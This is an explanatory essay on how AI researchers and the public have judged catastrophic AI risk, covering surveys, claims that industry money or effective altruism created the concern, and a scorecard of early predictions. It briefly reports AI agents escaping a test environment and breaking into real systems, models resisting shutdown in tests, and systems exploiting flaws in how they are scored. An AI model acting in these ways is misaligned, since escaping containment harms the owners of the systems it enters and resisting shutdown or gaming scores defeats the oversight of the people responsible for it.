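Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts gives several reasons to think they do. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team offered payment so that people without strong views would take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left when extinction came up. The best evidence is that people who had thought about smarter-than-human machines only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5 per cent. People who had hardly considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey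 to promote a cause.

Grace knows that some groups were less likely to reply. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

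Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how this would happen (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Grace answered that at least one survey should find out whether researchers think existential risk is a concern.

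Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is fair, but specifying a mechanism raised the estimates. Grace asked some respondents a narrower version of the question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for the version that covered every cause. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, but no respondent contradicted themselves, because each version went to different people, chosen at random. Mentioning loss of control can therefore double the median answer, so 5 per cent is not a precise measurement.

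Questions about dates are even more sensitive to wording. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When Grace asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, they gave 2116. The 69-year gap is good support for doubting that researchers can forecast AI at all. Grace concedes that the numbers are rough guesses but argues that they still disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and rough guesses are enough for that.

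### Two differently worded checks

In 2022 a group of language-technology researchers surveyed their field and received 480 replies. Thirty-six per cent agreed that decisions by AI systems "could plausibly" cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Improve the News' *Survey* carried the headline that 36 per cent of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe, which is a stronger claim, because a person can find an event plausible and still put its chance at 1 per cent.

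The organisers recruited volunteers openly, so people with strong opinions were more likely to take part. They had no connection with Grace's team, and they asked respondents whether they agreed with statements instead of asking for probabilities. Like Grace, they found that a large minority, but not a majority, took the danger seriously.

A much larger survey seems at first to contradict both. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 completed surveys from AI researchers, collected by a team at University College London in mid-2024. Only 3.4 per cent of answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, while 4.0 per cent mentioned alignment and control and 3.9 per cent the concentration of power.

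O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology and that public debate exaggerates extreme risks. Very few of the researchers they surveyed put extinction first, but their question measured priorities, whereas Grace's measured probabilities. A researcher could think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and be certain that AI will flood elections with false information. She could consistently answer "misinformation" to O'Donovan's survey and "5 per cent" to Grace's.

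This survey also has a lower response rate than Grace's. The team reports 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3 per cent of the 99,516 the team invited. But its open question has an advantage over Grace's questions, because it doesn't suggest extinction to respondents.

Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of the same respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits. But about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent supported it. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, about 41 per cent, expected both high risks and high benefits.

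### Are sceptics just less familiar with the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested whether sceptics doubt the risk because they haven't encountered the arguments for it, an explanation that many worried people favour. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 replies.

About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Agreement with the first is evidently weak evidence of strong concern. Forty-two per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, the same objection McCarthy, Ng and LeCun had made.

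Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, a central premise of Bostrom's case, or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all, which the results don't support.)

Those who knew more were more worried. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight (the problem of supervising systems too capable for people to check easily), 15 per cent thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

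But this doesn't show that learning about the arguments makes people worry:

- The numbers are tiny. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so 15 per cent of them is about four people.
- About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme that Field had attended. They know the terms because of their jobs, and they probably chose those jobs because they were worried.
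- The link between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the differences in opinion.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read a randomly chosen short passage by Russell, Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not discuss AI risk. Their opinions barely changed. One passage is a weak test, and only 87 people got past this stage, but the experiment does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

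Sceptical experts' ignorance of the arguments is still a reason to give their views less weight on this question, as Karnofsky concluded in 2016, but it is no reason to think they are wrong.

### The latest answers

Grace conducted her most recent survey in 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 researchers took part and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

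If over half gave at least 10 per cent, the median was at least 10 per cent, apparently double the 2023 figure, but opinion may have changed much less than that. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents already gave 10 per cent or more, depending on the version of the question, and the version about losing control already had a median of 10 per cent. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can stay at 5 per cent for years while opinion shifts, then jump to 10 when a few people in the middle change their answers.

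Newer evidence is patchier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the companies. Twenty-five hand-picked people can't represent a profession, and Krueger had feared extinction for more than a decade. But the 2009 AAAI panel was also hand-picked, and its members doubted that an intelligence explosion was a realistic prospect.

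In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That question can't extend Grace's series because it is about policy, and a person might want to slow down because of jobs or cyberattacks.

### Which trends survive?

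The safest comparisons are between surveys that repeated the same question, because the groups and questions differ so much. Who is asked can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a version of Grace's extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, and the median answer before the talks was between 40 and 60 per cent.

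The clearest trend is growing support for safety research, from just under half of Grace's respondents in 2016 to 72 per cent in 2024. The largest rise appeared in the survey Grace ran in summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. Some of the rise may reflect a change in what researchers mean by safety, which by 2022 included many ordinary engineering problems.

Expected dates also moved, by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, while the median risk estimate stayed at 5 per cent. Like Hinton, researchers as a group seem to have changed their minds more about timing than about control.

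No survey of the wider profession has found that most researchers expect a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, about 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of that group put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5 per cent or more.

### The public

The public now seems more worried than researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 British government survey, in which 28 per cent of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, about three times the share of researchers who thought so. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

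*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five American polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The figure was 64 per cent in one of the latest polls, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

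None of the 2026 polls repeats the YouGov question, so they don't show whether fear of extinction has grown since 2025. "Somewhat likely" is also vague, and people can say it to a pollster without consequence.

### How far were the early worriers from their peers?

The table compares people who were worried at each date with the best available evidence about their colleagues.

| Date | People who were worried | Their peers |
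|---|---|---|
| 1970–72 | Good thought even a small chance of an early ultraintelligent machine deserved attention | Almost half saw a substantial or overwhelming risk of takeover |
| 2009–11 | Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" | The AAAI panel doubted that people would lose control on a large scale |
| 2013–14 | Yudkowsky put the danger above 50% | The most cited authors gave an average of 8% |
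| 2021–22 | People working on long-term AI risk gave medians of 20% and 30% | Researchers at two leading conferences gave a median of 5% |
| 2023–24 | Hinton gave 10% to 50% | Medians ranged from 5% to 10% or slightly more |

The figures in the fourth row for people working on AI risk come from *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey with 44 replies. Respondents estimated how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, either because people did too little safety research or because AI systems did not do what their makers intended. These outcomes include more than extinction, so the comparison overstates the gap somewhat.

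The early researchers who worried about AI risk were probably most isolated between about 2000 and 2012, not at the beginning. Nearly half the computer scientists Michie polled held a view of the danger close to Good's. Yudkowsky and Bostrom began their work when the field's leaders thought it part of their job to reassure the public. By 2016 most researchers accepted that there was some risk, and by 2022 most wanted more work on safety.

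Researchers have changed their views much less on how large the danger is. A typical researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5 per cent. That is still far from Yudkowsky's view in 2014 that catastrophe was more likely than not, but it is also far from the view of Ng, who in 2015 compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

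## Did money or ideology create the concern?

In September 2026, much of the public argument about catastrophic AI risk shifted from whether the danger was real to who wanted people to believe in it. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a large model acquires most of its abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

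Many people thought the concern about catastrophic AI risk was some kind of stunt, but they disagreed about who was behind it. Scribner reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) that President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" and that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Critics on the left blamed the AI companies.

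### Warnings as advertising

People who blame the companies attribute several motives to them. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) agrees that the warnings advertise the technology's power. The linguist Emily Bender thinks the warnings also distract people from harms such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode suspects executives of trying "to scare lawmakers into passing regulation they get to write", a form of regulatory capture.

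The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the story of catastrophic AI risk on the public, though his account doesn't require anyone to have lied. He says the industry drew on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and encouraged people to see its leaders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks this worked so well that the companies "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He grants that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking gave the same warning years ago, and mainly objects that journalists let the industry decide who counts as an expert. Ball (2026) had already argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

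Some of these motives can be tested against what the companies did. If the companies wanted favourable rules, they should have supported laws that would burden their rivals more than themselves. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable models, which fits this motive because licences are harder for newcomers to get. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that was aimed at models costing more than $100 million to train and would have spared most small competitors. Someone could reply that OpenAI wants only rules it has written itself, but then neither supporting nor opposing regulation would count against the explanation.

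The advertising motive is harder to test. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums while warning about their own technology, so the warnings evidently didn't frighten investors away, but nobody knows whether the companies would have raised less if they had kept quiet.

### A family of utopian ideologies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI's present harms, blames an ideology more than a sales strategy. She wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

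In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres extended the charge to seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the wish to bring about the singularity), cosmism (the hope of spreading through the universe and remaking it), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, people who want AGI quickly and people who fear it mostly share a vision of enhanced or digital beings spread across space, but disagree about how to get there. They think this vision explains why companies are trying to build AGI instead of safer systems for particular jobs.

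Much of this fits the record. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were transhumanists who wanted superintelligence, and several early researchers belonged to more than one of these movements. But the ideology explains the wish to build superintelligence better than it explains the fear of it. Yudkowsky was most utopian in the 1990s, when he thought a superintelligence was bound to do the right thing, and he became afraid when he gave up that belief. Wiener reached much the same fear in 1960 without hoping for a transhumanist future.

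The link to eugenics is real in some cases. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Omohundro's argument about the chess robot does not depend on any view of heredity, so rejecting Huxley's beliefs does not refute it.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres gives too much weight to these movements' fondness for wild thought experiments. It calls members' search for purpose in improving the world "perfectly natural and not especially sinister". This is a fair defence of ordinary members, but it is less reassuring about people who run AI laboratories, because they have the means to act on an unusual vision of the future.

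### A funded network

The Trump administration blames an organised campaign for the concern. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, says groups linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) also mentions a memo in which the White House accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", presumably because some of its donors fund work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.

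Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, makes the most detailed version of this case. His article in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown:

- On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into real computer systems.
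- Two days later, two members of Congress introduced bills on AI safety. Both had received donations from Anthropic.
- On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it.
- Guidelight's Page Hedley had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016. He later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation.

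These links show that some of the organisers knew one another and shared donors, as people in most campaigns do. They don't show that anyone planned the events in advance, and OpenAI's agents caused the incident that led to the letter. Even if the network was ready to exploit an accident, that doesn't mean it created the danger.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026) applies the same explanation to Coxon. Goertzel has been trying to build AGI for decades and once directed research at the Singularity Institute, so he knows the field well and has a stake in the argument. He calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who went to work in the industry and then chose when to speak out.

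Goertzel's evidence is that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology", in 2021, before he worked on large language models. The college had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That figure comes from a think tank's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel himself calls it "online gossip at this point". He also notes that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had long advised people to take jobs at AI laboratories and change them from within, which he says "isn't a stupid idea, really". He accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt.

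If Goertzel is right, Coxon's fear didn't come from something he saw inside a laboratory, so his resignation is weaker evidence of danger than it first seemed. But it also means that no company taught him the fear to sell its products. He is still a useful witness to what his colleagues believed. By Goertzel's account, he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which would be a strange choice if he were trying to generate publicity for the company.

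### What the dates rule out

On 15 October Scott Alexander answered the people who blamed the companies. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

The dates strongly support him on who worried first. The table compares each suspected source with concern that is older than it.

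| Suspected source | When it began | Earlier evidence of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Companies trying to build AGI | DeepMind, 2010 | Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks |
| Effective altruism | 2009 to 2011 | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 |
| The Extropians | Late 1980s | Wiener's essay of 1960 and Michie's poll of 1972 |

So none of them invented the concern. Among individuals, Dario Amodei is the clearest case. He discussed the danger with Yudkowsky in the 2013 transcript, when he was a biophysicist, and spoke about an arms race in 2017, when he was an OpenAI employee with no company of his own to promote.

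Alexander adds a story from *The New Yorker* about Hedley, whom Wang presents as part of the network. In 2017 Amodei hired Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how a coalition of laboratories might avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. He recalls that Greg Brockman kept returning to the questions of how to raise more money and how to win. This is Hedley's memory of someone he disagreed with, and Brockman's emails from January 2018 show that he did worry about a race. But the story suggests that fear of a race coexisted at OpenAI with the wish to win one. It also makes it hard to believe that Hedley took up the subject for a campaign in 2026.

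Alexander writes that two outside experts, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Alexander also lists people who left AI companies and then warned the public. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. These cases show that some people spoke out despite a financial reason not to, but not how common their view is, because employees who leave without being worried rarely make the news. The surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of how common the concern is, and many respondents were academics.

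Dates also can't show how companies use the concern now. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. According to Alexander, Amodei constantly insisted in those years that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. He may have been sincere, and the announcement may still have been good for business. Sincerity wouldn't refute Ball's argument, because he thinks the industry believes its own story.

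Dates also can't rule out that money decided which worries grew. In 1970 Good called for an association to study the danger, and Michie tried for years to raise money for a second conference without success. The concern became a field of research only after rich donors began to fund it. Funding therefore very likely explains much of the field's size, and perhaps why this concern received more attention than other possible dangers from AI.

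### When does the origin of a belief matter?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. The dream gave chemists little reason to believe in the ring, but they found good evidence for it elsewhere.

Josh Marshall, the founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, notes in the site's article *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere, both among the people developing AI and among those sounding the alarm. In another article for the site, *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he calls the popular versions of their ideas "absurd and nonsensical" and admits that their prominence gives him pause. But he also writes that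 the absurdity of these ideas doesn't show that AI is fine.

The origin of a belief matters to someone who has to take another person's word for it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, then hears a warning. How much the reader should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give the warning if AI is dangerous than if it isn't. The figures below are invented.

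| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable person with nothing to gain | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| A company that gains a little from warning | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| A company that warns just as often either way | 80% | 80% | 10% |

In the last row, the company's motive completely explains its warning, so the warning provides no evidence and the reader's estimate stays at 10 per cent. Concluding from the motive that the danger must be imaginary would be the genetic fallacy. The speaker's motives matter even less when the speaker offers an argument or an experiment that others can check. For example, the boat that circled a lagoon to collect points would be just as informative whoever had programmed it.

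The origin of a view also matters when several people seem to share it. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall says a friend tried to reassure him that the risks were real by sending him a report from the RAND Corporation, an old American research institute with close government ties. He found its proposals sensible, but its footnotes led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Toby Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill and the institutes around them. If RAND's researchers relied on those sources for their view of the risk, their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. Marshall said he didn't know who the reliable narrators were, which is a reasonable complaint from someone who can't assess the technical arguments himself.

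A reader who discounts warnings about AI because of the interests of the people giving them should apply the same standard to people who aren't worried. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Forlini (2026) writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration fears a slowdown would help China and damage a stock market that AI shares have lifted. These interests don't make LeCun or the administration wrong, and the same is true of people who worry about AI.

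### Who paid whom

The financial ties between effective altruism and the AI companies are real, and critics sometimes describe them loosely. These are the main ones:

| Date | Money from | Money to | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | OpenAI | A $30 million grant to what was then purely a non-profit |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | An early investment |
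| 2022 | Bankman-Fried's companies | Anthropic | A $500 million investment, which their bankruptcy estate later sold |
| 2026 onwards | Anthropic's founders | Charities of their choice | A pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth |

There are also personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

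In the first three rows, people who already believed in the danger gave money to companies, so the companies can't have been buying the belief with these payments. The last row is more worrying, because if much of the founders' money goes to groups that study or criticise AI companies, those groups will depend on a fortune made by one of those companies. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile article, puts spending by six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion in 2025 and expects it to grow with Anthropic's success. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its public share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticises the movement for increasingly giving its money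 to other effective altruists.

The Amodeis respond partly by rejecting the effective altruist label, though this doesn't change who invested in their company. Scribner reports that neither has identified as an effective altruist. Dario now distances himself from the movement, though eNCA describes him as a key figure in its early days.

Robinson answers that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health and development have for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to launch the movement, makes a similar defence in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He says that its members have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This spending is good evidence against the charge that effective altruists care only about imaginary people in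 the far future. But they could still have shaped the study of AI risk, because a small share of a large budget can provide most of the funding in a small field.

### "Too close" to the companies

People who share the concern often make the opposite accusation, that effective altruists have been too gentle with AI companies. In a March 2023 comment on the forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (Akash, 2023), Geoffrey Miller urged effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat careless AI companies as the real existential risk. The essay *What just happened?* says the community rarely criticised companies building AGI until recently. It blames people who accepted arguments about how to make AGI go well and were committed to "almost never calling out misuse of those arguments". OpenAI's founders used such an argument to justify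 their new laboratory in 2015.

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has also become too open to handing the future over to AI, and he wants "humanists" to lead instead. The magazine *AI Frontiers* published his article on 19 November.

Anthropic has argued for years that powerful AI is coming whatever it does, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a similar argument. The argument depends on the company being willing to slow down when it matters. Coxon evidently doubted that it would be. Ball reports that he wrote that both of his former employers were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

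Williams and the administration both distrust the movement, but for opposite reasons. Sacks thinks people exaggerate the danger because they are paid to. Williams thinks their financial ties make them unwilling to stop the companies. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic, or hopes for a grant from someone who does, stands to lose money if governments halt AI development, so the incentives support Williams's view better. But people don't always follow their incentives, as Coxon's resignation showed.

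## How have the early predictions fared?

The early researchers were mostly wrong about when powerful AI would arrive and how people would build it, but they were better at describing how it would misbehave. Their critics' most common mistake was to expect that people would understand AI before it became powerful.

Selective examples can make either side look good, so the table follows a rule. It includes a prediction if someone who took a leading part in the argument made it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and based a plan, a warning or a reassurance on it. This includes predictions people later withdrew.

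| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Machines will follow the letter of a badly chosen purpose | Trained systems often exploit flaws in how people score them | Borne out |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will probably arrive before 2000 | None arrived | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | People will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | AI was general by 2023, but not superhuman | Mixed |
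| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI will probably arrive by about 2033 | Seven years remain | Untested |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and threaten extinction | It did neither | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999–2001 | His own small project can build superintelligence by about 2010 | It built nothing of the kind | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A small team with little hardware will find the key insights | Large companies train AI on vast amounts of hardware and data | Wrong |
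| Omohundro, 2008 | Capable machines will resist shutdown unless designers take great care | Some models do in tests, but clearer instructions often stop them | Mixed |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Competition will put pressure on safety | Companies race, and some of their own staff have asked governments to slow them | Borne out |
| Soares, 2016 | It will be hard to extract what people value in a form a machine can use | Language models judge everyday cases well | Mixed |
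| Samuel, 1964 (critic) | People can't build a machine they don't understand | They train neural networks that nobody fully understands | Wrong |
| McCarthy, 1972 (critic) | Understanding will come before policy is needed | Governments are making policy without it | Wrong |
| Hanson, 2008 (critic) | Many small insights and shared knowledge will keep rivals close | Several companies are close, but AI may now be speeding up the leaders | Mixed |
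| Ng, 2015 (critic) | The danger is too distant for anyone to work on productively | Useful experiments began within two years | Wrong |
| Etzioni, 2016 (critic) | Superintelligence is more than 25 years away, if it ever comes | Fifteen years remain | Untested |
| Garfinkel, 2020 (critic) | Machines may learn human preferences from examples, as they learned faces | Language models largely did | Borne out |
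| LeCun, 2022 (critic) | Text alone will never teach a model that objects move with a table | Models answered such questions within about a year | Wrong |

The verdicts don't add up to a score, because a vague warning is much easier to get right than a date.

The failed predictions got the dates wrong, but their broader claim that AI would become general and powerful within decades has held up. That claim deserves limited credit. Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil gave dates from before 2000 to 2045, so one of them was likely to be close. Many sceptics also expected much the same, including many of the experts Kruel interviewed in 2011.

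### Yudkowsky's misses

In 2022 Yudkowsky began to write as if AI were practically certain to kill everyone. That June, Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was clever and had thought about AI for a long time. He listed bad predictions Yudkowsky had made and acknowledged that the list was cherry-picked.

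At about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought that somebody was virtually certain to misuse it. Garfinkel finds this relevant despite Yudkowsky's age at the time, because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than other people that a new technology would soon destroy humanity.

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his team's AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The Singularity Institute was also designing a programming language called Flare for building this AI. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could, but it contributed nothing obvious to later AI.

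The most important failed prediction comes from the 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team combining a few deep insights with published research to write a program that could reprogram itself, "a brain in a box in a basement". He argued that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, and that a small difference in brain design separates people from chimpanzees.

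Garfinkel answers that even if a short program could produce a mind, running it might still take enormous computing power. That is roughly what happened. The code that trains a language model is fairly short, but training a leading one takes a warehouse full of processors and much of the text on the internet. Yudkowsky had expected people to design a mind rather than train one.

Hanson's position has held up better because he put more emphasis on hardware and data, though neither debater foresaw deep learning. He also praised CYC, a project to encode common sense as a huge collection of hand-written facts, and CYC now looks like a dead end.

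Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied under Garfinkel's post that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" in a new field. He argued that people with no failed predictions have mostly made no bold claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should still shift their views in his general direction, as many researchers had done over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker can still give bad probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

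Another commenter showed how much it matters. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction by pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it helps in half of them, which makes the same work 5,000 times as valuable. (The 99.99 figure was second-hand, and another reader guessed that Yudkowsky was nearer 95.)

Ngo seems right that Yudkowsky is worth reading, and Garfinkel seems right to distrust Yudkowsky's risk estimates. Garfinkel later admitted that he had not shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's failed predictions against his early insights, but he stood by his claim that the record shows a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Garfinkel himself estimated the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

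### Do language models refute the old argument?

In his parable "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagined a man who wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building. A device grants the wish by hurling her out of it. The wish left out nearly everything the man cared about. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI made the same point with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. He called this a "pretty realistic" fictional portrayal of AI.

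ChatGPT doesn't behave like the broom. If someone asks it how to get their mother out of a burning building, it doesn't suggest throwing her. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, said that people at MIRI should therefore admit that part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected. He divided the problem in two:

- Someone has to produce a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
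- Someone has to make a powerful AI pursue high scores on that function.

He thought GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether that outcome is good or bad. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer.

MIRI's defenders replied that the worry was always about what a machine pursues. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, put it as "the genie knows but doesn't care". Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia and learn human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

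The documents support both sides. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda repeated the point from its reply to Davis that understanding what people want is not enough. But the same agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". MIRI's researchers evidently expected trouble with both problems.

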